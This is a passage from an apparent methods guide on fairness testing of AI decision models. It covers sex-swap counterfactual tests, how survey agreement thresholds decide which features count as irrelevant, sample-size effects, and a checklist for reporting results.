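The evaluator then swaps the applicants' sexes in 200 pairs. The model chooses the man in both versions of 54 pairs and the woman in both versions of 6, so the applicant it chooses changes in 60 pairs. The failure rate is 30 percent by the majority view in A and B. The evaluator reports no failure rate for C, where most people consider sex relevant, but states that 22 percent of people there would count all 60 changes as failures. Because sex is also a protected feature, the evaluator reports 60 violations of the floor if the law forbids any distinction by sex, or 54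 if it allows a preference for women.

#### What a higher threshold costs

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' results show how easily a strict agreement threshold can leave a test with no items. In one of their samples, 196 online workers rated the ten kinds of information used in bail decisions. The most widely rejected kind was school grades and behavior, which 71 percent called unfair to use. The table treats "unfair to use" as a stand-in for "irrelevant".

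| Threshold | Features that pass | Largest share who did not call a passing feature unfair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 of 10 | None pass |
| 70% | 2 of 10 | 30% |
| 60% | 4 of 10 | 36% |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 49% |

If 80 percent of respondents must consider a feature unfair for it to be tested, no feature qualifies. A threshold of 50 percent includes half of the features, but almost half of the respondents did not consider one of these unfair. No single threshold is correct, so the evaluator has to choose one before seeing how many respondents considered each feature unfair. Otherwise, the choice could reflect which features the evaluator wanted to test.

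An overall share can also hide disagreement within a population. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites earlier work in which very liberal Americans considered using such features in bail decisions less fair than very conservative Americans did. If 95 percent of one half of a country and 65 percent of the other half call a feature irrelevant, the national share is 80 percent, although more than a third of the second half disagree. If the survey is large enough, the evaluator should also apply the threshold to each of the main groups.

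Sample size matters most near the threshold. With 400 respondents, a population needs an observed share of about 84 percent for the usual 95 percent confidence interval to lie entirely above 80 percent. With 100 respondents, it needs about 87 percent. In the example, B's 84 percent only just qualifies, while C's 22 percent would be far too low with any reasonable sample size.

### What to report

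A reader should be able to find out whose judgments a test used without asking the people who built it. A report should include:

- **Model and prompt:** the exact version of the model annotator, its developer, the date, and the full instructions it received.
- **Language:** the language of the instructions, the cases and the survey, and who translated them.
- **Label checks:** who wrote each feature, who called it irrelevant, who checked that judgment, and how many cases they read.
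- **Floor:** the protected features, the law or document behind them, who interpreted it, and whether the test counts changes in both directions.
- **Populations:** who answered the survey, how the evaluator recruited them, how many there were in each population and main group, and the exact question.
- **Threshold:** the level, when the evaluator set it, and which features would pass at a higher and a lower level.
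- **Results by population:** the failure rate for each population, as Lee and colleagues recommend for each group of human judges, along with the features behind it, since the 20-feature example showed that equal rates can hide different failures. For each disputed feature, give the share in each population who call it irrelevant and the direction in which the model's verdicts changed.
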